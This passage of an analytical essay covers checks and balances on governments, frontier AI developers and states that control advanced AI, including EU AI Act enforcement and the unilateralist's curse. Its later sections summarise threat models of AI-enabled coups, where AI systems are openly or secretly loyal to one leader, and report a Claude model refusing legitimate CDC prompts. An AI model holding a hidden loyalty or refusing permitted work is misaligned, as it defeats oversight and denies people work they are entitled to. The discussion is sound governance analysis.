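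South Korea came close to testing the argument in an emergency. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 of its 300 members entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied. Opposition parties held 192 seats, enough for a majority on their own, although 18 members of Yoon's party joined them. Impeachment required 200 votes, and the first attempt failed when Yoon's party boycotted it. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, at least 12 of them from his party, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office.

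If Yoon's party had held a loyal majority, the constitution might not have stopped him. The deciding votes for impeachment came from a dozen politicians in his own party, who had seen crowds outside the building demanding impeachment.

### How many voters will punish their own side

Politicians are more likely to stand up to their party if they expect voters to do the same. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how many Americans would. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 people to make a total of 21,604 choices between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that a governor from the candidate's own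 party should ignore court rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

Candidates with no undemocratic position won 50 per cent of the vote on average, while those with one won 38.3 per cent. When candidates combined parties and policies as real ones usually do, the penalty for an undemocratic position shrank to 3.5 percentage points. Only about 13 per cent of respondents would desert an undemocratic candidate from their own party if that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats behaved much alike, and both were stricter with the other party's candidates than with their own.

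Ignorance doesn't explain this, because one to three weeks earlier the great majority of the same people had recognised the undemocratic practices in a list they rated. They cared about other things as well. Graham and Svolik model the choice by assuming that a voter's support for a candidate falls in proportion to the squared distance between their policies, and by a further fixed amount if the candidate is undemocratic.

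Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, voters are spread evenly along the scale, and the fixed amount that undemocratic conduct counts against a candidate is 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6 and the one at 6 turns undemocratic, he loses everyone between 5 and 6, or 10 per cent of the electorate. A voter at 6 is exactly undecided, because her own candidate's conduct counts 4 against him and his rival's policies count 2² = 4 against the rival. If the candidates instead stand at 2 and 8, only voters between 5 and 5.33 desert, or about 3 per cent. Voters value democracy equally in both cases, but switching candidates in the second means giving up more on policy. In the experiment, an electorate that saw little difference between the candidates' policies would have cut an undemocratic candidate's vote by 12.9 points. Among those who saw the greatest difference, the loss was about 3 points.

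A small penalty can still decide a close election. A 3.5-point loss defeats a candidate who expected 53 per cent of the vote, but not one who expected 60. This check therefore works best where parties are evenly matched, and worst in districts and states that one party dominates.

Imaginary elections may exaggerate how principled voters are. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020), a review of experiments on corruption, found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in surveys but nothing on average in field experiments, where researchers inform real voters before a real election. Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, a 2017 special election in Montana in which the Republican candidate for Congress assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik compared their votes with those cast on election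 day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against him. But this was a single election, and an assault may offend people for reasons unrelated to press freedom.

Averages across many experiments can also mislead. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, reports that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour overall, but warns that this result hides an important subset of contests. An undemocratic candidate is restrained only if enough of his own supporters leave him, so a large penalty among voters who would have rejected him anyway has no effect.

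Some voters may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen ran a candidate-choice experiment in Poland and classified people by how strongly they endorsed liberal norms such as minority rights and the rule of law. They found that people's ideas of democracy affected whether they recognised and punished violations. Someone who thinks democracy means the majority gets its way may see an attack on the courts as democratic. This adds to the doubts about how much people agree on the subtler kinds of abuse.

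### Why voters might choose to remove checks

The voters discussed so far tolerated undemocratic conduct in exchange for something else. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) ask why a majority would actively vote to remove checks on a president. Venezuelans did so in 1999, when 72 per cent of those voting approved a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and gave Hugo Chávez more power. In 2008, 64 per cent of Ecuadorian voters approved similar changes for Rafael Correa, and in 2009, 61 per cent of Bolivian voters did the same for Evo Morales.

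In this model, most people are poor and want the government to tax the rich and give the money to the poor. The president cares partly about poor people and partly about enriching himself. Checks stop him from taking public money. But a president who can't steal has more use for a bribe, so the rich can bribe him with less money.

Suppose taxes raise 100. An unchecked president keeps 30 and gives 70 to the poor. He already has everything he wants, so the rich can't profitably offer him enough to change his mind. A president under checks keeps nothing and gives all 100 to the poor, unless the rich organise and bribe him, in which case the poor get nothing.

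| | The rich can't organise a bribe | The rich can organise a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| President under checks | The poor get 100 | The poor get 0 |
| President without checks | The poor get 70 | The poor get 70 |

If the chance of a successful bribe is *q*, checks give the poor 100(1 − *q*) on average. They do better without checks when *q* is above 30 per cent. If taxes raised 200 and the unchecked president still took 30, the threshold would fall to 15 per cent. The model therefore predicts that voters will remove checks more readily where there is more to redistribute, as in countries with oil. (This is the version in which politicians care a good deal about money. If they care more about the poor, a bribed president still gives the poor something, and the threshold no longer depends on how much taxes raise.)

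Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the rich gain from getting better at bribery only up to the threshold. Beyond it, voters abolish the checks, leaving the rich worse off than if they had less influence. Giving the rich more power in the legislature can backfire in the same way. An honest court helps preserve the other checks. If *q* is 50 per cent, the voters in the example will remove them, but if a court prevents half the bribes, the effective chance falls to 25 per cent and the voters will keep them. The main result also holds when the legislature has a full veto over policy, so it applies directly to the veto players that Tsebelis described.

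The evidence for the model comes mainly from the three countries. Each president told voters that an oligarchy controlled the politicians, and earlier presidents who had promised change had failed to deliver it. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the presidents argued in speeches that checks make presidents cheaper to bribe, and voters may simply have trusted a popular leader. Peru fits the model less well. During an insurgency and after years of economic chaos, Alberto Fujimori closed its congress in 1992, and voters later approved a constitution that gave him more power. People who wanted order had a reason to support him whether or not he taxed the rich.

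The model also assumes that voters choose only once, with no later election. A real president who escapes control may use that freedom to make himself impossible to remove, and then the poor can't enforce their side of the bargain. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021 under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, who stayed in office. Voters in Bolivia and Ecuador kept more of their power. Bolivians refused in 2016 to let Morales run for another term, although the courts later allowed it. Ecuadorians restored a two-term limit in 2018, and in November 2025 they rejected President Daniel Noboa's proposal for an assembly to write another constitution.

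A version of the model with more general assumptions about what politicians want predicts that greater inequality makes voters more willing to remove checks, because redistribution is worth more to them. Consistent with this, Rau and Stokes (2024) compared democracies around the world in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* and found that the more unequal ones ran a greater risk of electing leaders who erode democracy. Wealthy and long-established democracies were not immune. But Rau and Stokes note that inequality also contributes to polarisation, which would make fewer voters willing to punish their own side. Both explanations predict the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't show whether voters are trading checks for redistribution or just refusing to vote for the other party.

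If voters are making the trade that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, checks fail because they prevent one kind of abuse but leave people without the benefits they want from government. Reducing bribery, or delivering those benefits in another way, would then help protect the checks. If polarisation is the cause, improving public services such as clinics might change few votes.

### Courts, elections and the repair of damage

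Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) looked at which democracies have survived attacks by their own leaders since 1900. Once a serious decline had begun, only about one democracy in five avoided a breakdown. Democracies whose courts had more power over the executive were more likely to survive. Strong courts may have helped them survive, or strong courts and survival may both result from a political culture in which presidents obey judges. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate these two explanations.

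Brazil's institutions continued to function after Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 presidential election, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power. But voters had already removed him from office, by less than two percentage points. Judges face much less danger in putting a former president on trial than in trying to restrain a sitting one.

Removing such a leader may not end the danger. Kaufman (2025) surveys countries he calls "recovering backsliders", including the United States, where Donald Trump attacked democratic institutions both before and after Joe Biden's term. In 2020 Americans used the removal power that Popper valued, though not entirely peacefully, and four years later they voted Trump back in.

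Poland shows how a constitution can hinder democratic recovery. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with judges it trusted. It lost its majority in 2023, but its ally, President Andrzej Duda, stayed in office. Instead of signing bills to reform the courts, he sent them to the same tribunal for review. The new government lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, and in 2025 voters elected another president backed by Law and Justice. The veto that an opposing president could have used to protect independent courts in 2015 was protecting the party's changes to them ten years later.

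## Checks on private AI developers

Polish voters could dismiss the Law and Justice government, even though they couldn't undo everything it had done, but people outside a company can't vote out its executives. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, answers to its board and shareholders, and sometimes mainly to a single shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him.

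Another difference is that a minister generally needs legal authority to act, whereas a developer, like the cannery owner, may do anything the law doesn't forbid. A developer can release a new model unless a rule already prohibits it, so a veto over new rules protects the developer.

Some of a developer's decisions resemble a government's. If a hospital, a bank and a tax office all depend on a model from one company, that company's choices about design, price and access affect people who never bought anything from it. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) describes this as market power turning into the power to set rules and points out that Europe regulates AI but depends on foreign companies for the infrastructure.

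### Ten chances to make the same mistake

Suppose ten developers can each release a model that finds security flaws in software, and that releasing it would do more harm than good because criminals would use it. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release would be beneficial. One release is enough to do the harm. The chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead is

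1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In its model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive acts. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does so is about 50 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, whereas in Condorcet's theorem the majority decides.

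The 40 per cent figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent and that all ten developers aim at the common good. The first assumption is doubtful because developers use similar tests and hire each other's staff. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of at least one wrongful release would stay at 5 per cent. The second assumption matters too. If fear of losing customers to a rival raised each developer's chance of a wrongful release to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 65 per cent.

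Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence. If they can't, each could ask whether it would still favour the release if it learned that the other nine had decided against it. Or they could keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In our example, requiring just one other developer to agree would cut the risk from 40 per cent to about 9. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

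Deciding who should belong to the group is harder. A developer that considered the model too dangerous may never have built it, so a vote among those able to release it would leave out some of the people most opposed. It would also leave out the millions who would bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. These problems are serious for a preventive thinker, because a vote among ten chief executives would restrain each of them but leave the group as powerful as before.

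A public regulator with a veto could represent everyone else. Suppose the regulator is as accurate as the reviewers in the earlier examples, approving 90 per cent of good releases and 30 per cent of harmful ones, and that its errors are independent of the developers'. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 possible releases would be harmful and, for simplicity, that developers always recognise the 900 good ones.

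| | One developer | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases without a regulator | 5 | 40 |
| Harmful releases that the regulator stops | 3.5 | 28 |
| Good releases that the regulator blocks | 90 | 90 |
| The veto is worthwhile if a harmful release does more harm than a good one does good by a factor of | 26 | 3.2 |

The case for an outside veto is therefore much stronger when many companies can act separately than when one company decides alone, but it is a case for having only one regulator. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same curse affects vetoes, because the most pessimistic veto holder decides for everyone. If ten regulators each had to approve a release, only 35 per cent of the good releases would get past all of them.

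### When acting alone does good

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle of conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds others who defied those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that habit, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

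These examples don't transfer easily to AI companies. Ellsberg and Tubman acted against people with power over them and faced prison or worse, while a company that releases a model early may gain customers. One reader of the essay pointed out that the curse also assumes everyone is judging the same common good. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had their own conduct to hide, so their agreement to keep the papers secret was poor evidence that leaking them was wrong.

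Armstrong (2016) raises a more useful objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Institutions often catch an optimist's mistakes later, so individuals don't need perfect judgment. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if there are signs of side effects, because later trials are meant to detect side effects. Armstrong thought the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. On this view, how cautious a developer should be depends on what checks will follow its decision.

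### What outsiders can do to a developer

The European Union has the strongest of the checks considered here. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In this report's terms, it can observe, block and punish. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so a model stays on sale until the Commission acts.

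The European Commission began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August, when it sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. By late November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

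These powers depend on having enough people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It will get much of its information from the developers. The law requires developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risks to test them for weaknesses and report serious incidents. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. A regulator that relies on a developer's own tests has the same problem as the legislature that relied on the minister's figures.

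Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned companies from selling or providing AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban is a precaution in Vermeule's sense, because officials don't have to weigh each product's benefits. It suits a case where nearly everyone recognises the abuse and little of value is lost. A ban on "dangerous models" would be much harder to write. For systems used in fields such as hiring and credit, the EU has instead delayed the main rules until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

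American states have relied more on observation. Illinois SB 315 is a measure for auditing developers. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and allows fines if they don't. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, SB 813 as first drafted in 2025 would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, which would have strengthened observation but weakened punishment. AB 1405, as drafted the same year, would have made AI auditors register with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. This would have helped the public check auditors, who may otherwise be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

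Developers have also made voluntary promises. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn about a dangerous model before its release, whereas an annual audit might come too late. But unless they can publish what they find or take it to a regulator, they depend on executives to act on it.

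Local governments have a veto, but only over buildings. Developers need *data centres*, large warehouses of computers, to train and run their models. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 of these projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the protests as a substitute for a public say over AI itself. They are a poor substitute, because refusing a building doesn't make the model safer and the company may build elsewhere. But people who fear for their jobs may have no other decision about AI to vote on.

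The table sorts these arrangements by what they let outsiders do.

| Arrangement | Observe | Block | Punish | Remove executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers over models | Yes | Yes, after release | Yes | No |
| EU ban on sexual-image systems | Through complaints | Yes, the whole category | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Through audits | Not through an audit alone | Not through an audit alone | No |
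| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Through certification | No | Weakens lawsuits | No |
| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Makes auditors accountable | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Through an outside auditor | No | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data-centre approvals | At planning hearings | Buildings only | No | No |

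The last column is the weakest. Popper wanted people to be able to remove bad rulers, but none of these arrangements lets the public remove a bad executive. A board can, although the removal may not last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board could legally remove him, but the company depended on people who preferred him.

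Companies can also resist public checks before they become law. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists lobbying, moving to countries with weaker rules and keeping the details of models secret. Governments can respond with audits, fines and antitrust cases, or by limiting a company's access to electricity and chips. Threatening to cut off a data centre's power would put pressure on a developer, but carrying out the threat would harm everyone who depends on the developer's models, so officials may hesitate to do it.

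### A company's veto over itself

A developer can also block its own release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A company is well placed to make such decisions because its engineers know more about an unreleased model than any regulator does and can stop a release before it causes harm.

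But the company also decides whether to use its veto, and may give it up when a rival gets ahead. The veto doesn't bind other developers. If one of the ten developers in our example always holds back, the chance of a wrongful release by at least one of the other nine is still 37 per cent. The developer that holds back does more good if it tells the others what it found.

Google once tried to let outsiders examine its decisions. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and stayed after Google bought it. Suleyman says he and his colleagues spent two years setting up an ethics board of nine independent members. The members could not block a technology, and they saw only what the company chose to show them. He still thought the board was a significant first step towards outside scrutiny.

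It collapsed within about a week. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Campaigners objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people and pressed other members to resign. Suleyman considers this a travesty. He says the episode also scared Google's parent company, Alphabet, out of a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

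The board was legally weak, so Google could close it as soon as it became embarrassing, whereas a government can't normally abolish a court the week after an unpopular decision. The dispute over James raises a different problem. Suleyman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that if companies let a wider public influence AI, they will have to share power with people whose views offend their staff more than James's did.

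### Giving the public a say in what developers build

Checks that block or punish can stop a company from releasing a harmful product but can't make it build a useful one. A developer might never make a medical assistant that works in a language spoken mainly by poor people, because few of them could pay for it. People who value democracy because it produces good government have proposed several ways to influence what developers build.

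One possible check on private AI developers is to ask the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Researchers sorted the participants into groups with similar opinions, favoured rules that had support across the groups, and trained a model on those rules. It performed about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Public input is therefore technically feasible, but the participants gave advice and had no power over the company, which decided what to ask, edited the answers and kept the right to ignore them.

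Public ownership would go further. A state laboratory could build tools that no company expects to profit from, and voters could hold a minister responsible for its work. Investing in private developers is easier, but may achieve less. Singh and Reuel list subsidies, research grants and priority access to chips among the ways governments make companies more powerful. A government that wants influence in return would need to attach conditions to the money or obtain voting shares. Both approaches also create a new danger by giving the state more control over AI.

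A third approach is to write rules that make some kinds of product more profitable than others. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, takes car safety as a model. Until the 1960s, American carmakers mostly blamed crashes on drivers. The engineer William Haddon instead treated a crash as a transfer of energy to a fragile body, and asked how the car could protect the passenger. MacCleery credits this idea with seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, and wants the equivalent of crash tests for AI, with standards that rise over time. The comparison works well for harms that engineers can measure, such as how often a chatbot encourages self-harm. But everyone agrees that a passenger should survive a crash, so the comparison is less helpful where people disagree about what an AI product should do.

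### Majorities, minorities and customers

Masley supports democracy and worries that AI could concentrate power, but he objects to some demands people make in democracy's name. He distinguishes *pluralist democracy*, which gives people with very different beliefs some control over government without letting one group impose its way of life, from *homogenizing democracy*, in which people look for the values of a supposedly good majority and make everyone live by them.

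He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If residents could vote on every building, they would probably refuse the Muslims a mosque. He sees the same impulse in campaigners who say nobody wants data centres, though about a quarter of Americans tell pollsters they use chatbots every day. He thinks a product should still be legal if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care.

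Masley similarly objects to letting majorities choose a model's values. He cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive than a negative view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and is glad that the main chatbots disagree with them. He would rather have different communities build their own models.

This is a strong objection to settling a model's opinions by simple majority vote. It is weaker against Anthropic's experiment, which looked for agreement across groups, although that method can still overlook a minority too small to form a group. The mosque is also a poor comparison for a data centre. Freedom of religion protects the mosque because of what it means to its members, whereas most towns already regulate factories and warehouses. Masley replies that data centres seem to burden their neighbours no more than other industry does. If he is right, councils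 have a reason to treat data centres like other industrial buildings, but not to deny residents any say.

Strong demand for chatbots doesn't show that the public has consented to what developers do. A customer can accept a risk only for herself, not for a neighbour who doesn't use the product. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the neighbour's risk is an external cost. People with more money also have more influence over a market, whereas each citizen has one vote. And customers often don't know what they are agreeing to. MacCleery complains that companies know a great deal about how their products affect people but seldom have to disclose it.

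A person can want a product and also want limits on the industry that makes it. Masley reports that for most of the things people use AI for, more say it helps than say it hurts, but that Americans also expect AI to make society worse. These answers are consistent, because someone who gives up her chatbot loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on the industry. She may sensibly keep using it while voting for stricter rules, just as a driver may support limits on exhaust fumes.

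Money can distort the vote as well. Brookings reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates favourable to the AI industry, started with $140 million, including a reported $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. MacCleery says more than 150 industry lobbyists worked to weaken Colorado's AI law, which lost its ban on algorithmic discrimination. The absence of a law is therefore weaker evidence that voters are content.

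Masley could accept most of this. He thinks people may democratically demand protection against dangerous weapons and concentrated corporate power, and he mainly objects that campaigners ignore AI's users. Demand is good evidence that a product benefits somebody, so a regulator should count it when weighing a ban. Masley's case for leaving a model's values to its maker also depends on the model being an ordinary private product. He says he has no interest in what the Taliban think a chatbot should say, but would reconsider if AI came to run all of society. Some models fall between these extremes because employers, schools and public offices rely on them, so people can't easily avoid them. A developer's claim to choose a model's values alone weakens as more people depend on the model in this way.

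### Checks and balances for AI systems

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose extending constitutional checks and balances to AI systems as well as the companies that make them. They divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and the AI systems that now exercise power of their own. An AI system counts as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts might qualify, but a spelling checker would not. They don't claim that such systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

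Each actor can check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it, and a company can limit what it is able to do. AI systems can in turn weaken the state by working faster than regulators can respond, or weaken workers by automating their jobs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use a map of these relationships to look for places where one actor has too much power, then propose two groups of remedies.

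The first group distributes power. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, people could override its high-stakes decisions, and its authority to decide would expire unless somebody renewed it. Public, private and open-source developers would also compete. The second group is centralised. It includes an oversight body that can demand evidence, a duty on companies to act in the interests of the people their systems affect, and public AI infrastructure. AI systems would be unable to make some decisions, such as criminal sentences.

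Several of these ideas would fill gaps in the current arrangements. An expiry date, like the ninety-day limit on emergency powers, would stop a bad system from continuing by default. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that one such system, used in Britain, automatically flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, and that claimants had no meaningful way to contest the decision.

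Treating the AI system as a separate actor is harder to justify. Madison expected senators to resist a president because they had ambitions of their own. A fraud detector has no such ambitions, and the company that trained it can change how it behaves. Counting the company and its system as checks on each other could repeat the mistake of expecting two branches of government run by the same party to check each other. It could also help a company avoid blame for what its system does. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle who should be accountable when an AI system causes harm.

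The local veto has problems too. It would let a town keep an unreliable system out of its schools, but it would also let a majority stop a minority from using a tool they value, as in Masley's example of the mosque. It also wouldn't protect the town from models released elsewhere. Criminals could use one of the ten developers' models to break into the local hospital's computers even if the town had refused to allow that model. The town needs the central oversight body for that kind of harm, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that such bodies can turn into "governance theater", with more and more committees and no decisions.

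## Checks on states that control advanced AI

Ministers who order the police to break up opposition meetings on health grounds need officers and clerks to carry out the order. Officers can refuse, arrive late or warn the organisers, and clerks can lose the paperwork. The constitution gives none of these people a veto, but together they often have one in practice, and the formal checks depend on it. A judge who orders a prisoner's release cannot enforce the order herself, so it works only if the jailers follow it when the minister tells them not to.

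South Korea's legislators relied on soldiers' informal veto, their ability to refuse orders, when they voted to end martial law in December 2024. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, says in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that several military commanders refused orders during the crisis, and that this probably prevented something worse.

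Refusal is an unreliable check. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent the army in under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal can also protect abuse. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal soldiers to escort them in, and the students depended on those soldiers to obey, whatever they thought of integration.

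### Power without other people's cooperation

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check altogether. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Every ruler, even a dictator, needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, so many people hold a little power.
2. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, some of them controlling robots, could do these people's work.
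3. A ruler who has replaced these people no longer needs them to agree.
4. So a few people, or just one, could take power or keep it without much support, even in an established democracy.

An AI system might be openly *loyal* to one leader, meaning that its training makes it follow that person's instructions even when they are illegal. This could happen without anyone plotting it. A head of state usually commands the armed forces, so it seems natural to train military systems to follow both the law and the head of state, and the people in charge may never decide which comes first when the two conflict. In a war or a natural disaster, leaders could also deploy such systems hurriedly, with little scrutiny.

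A system might instead have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve the government while furthering the interests of someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it, but possibly an official or a foreign state. Finally, a few people might have *exclusive access* to the most capable systems. If many groups had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check, but Davidson and his co-authors expect access to narrow because frontier models are becoming more expensive to build, AI that speeds up AI research could let one developer pull far ahead, and governments may merge private projects into one for security.

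Advanced AI can defeat three different checks on a state. AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader replace the people who could refuse an order. If their loyalty is secret, inspectors may find nothing wrong. If only one group has access to advanced AI, everyone else is too weak to resist that group.

Replacing many people with copies of one system also removes the variety among them. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. All ten would obey only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten copies of one AI system will mostly respond alike, so if that system obeys 80 per cent of unlawful orders, the order is more than seven times as likely to be carried out. But a system that obeys only 5 per cent of unlawful orders would be a better check than the ten officers. Real officers also influence each other. Forethought argues that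 military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect other soldiers to stay loyal to democratic institutions.

AI could weaken strikes in the same way. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI able to do nearly all work would take away the leverage people get from their labour. She can imagine a country that still holds elections but where a handful of people make the important decisions.

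Hadshar also worries that technology will change too fast for people to understand what is happening, particularly if powerful people are trying to confuse them. Checks designed for human officials could then fail just because they are slow. For example, a committee that can read fifty emergency orders a day could not supervise a ministry whose AI systems issue forty thousand.

### How strong is the argument?

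Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that earlier waves of automation also moved wealth and power to new people, such as factory owners, and that today's AI hasn't changed politics much. Hadshar agrees that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her prediction depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. Forethought's argument about coups, published in April 2025, likewise assumes systems far more capable than those available then. It doesn't depend on a fully automated army, however, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

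The argument shows that such a coup is possible, but not how likely it is, because there are no past cases to count and the scenarios that illustrate it are invented. Turley complained that Vermeule treated possible disasters as likely ones, and someone could make the same complaint here. But Vermeule's point about fat tails also applies, because a ruler who needs nobody's cooperation might never have to leave office. Even a small chance of getting such a ruler could justify precautions with minor drawbacks.

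AI could also make checks faster. A legislative committee could use its own AI systems to search a ministry's forty thousand orders for suspicious ones. Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically, whereas an official can give a spoken order that leaves no record. Keeping up with a ministry is therefore a problem mainly for a legislature that has worse AI than the ministry or can't see its records.

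### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace people who could refuse, the most direct remedy is to build systems that refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it, especially when the agents work for a government. Developers have begun to include similar instructions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compared Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asked Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

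Such rules are hard to write. Forethought lists several unsolved problems, such as which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an act is likely to be illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. A system that defers to the president's lawyers does not check the president, but one that relies on its own reading of the law gives the people who trained it a kind of veto.

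Mistaken refusals also do harm. In 2025, a general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic worked with the government to correct the problem, but even a short delay in the first week of an epidemic could lead to deaths.

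Suppose that a government gives its AI systems 100,000 orders, of which 100 are seriously unlawful, and that the systems refuse 95 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. They would stop 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones. The refusals are worthwhile if an unlawful order does more than about 10.5 times (999/95) as much harm as a lawful one does good. An order to arrest opposition leaders would easily do that much harm, but an order that breaks a record-keeping rule would not. This favours a more modest rule that Forethought also suggests, under which government systems would at least refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. Mistaken refusals would also matter less if refused orders went to a human official, who could carry them out and be held accountable.

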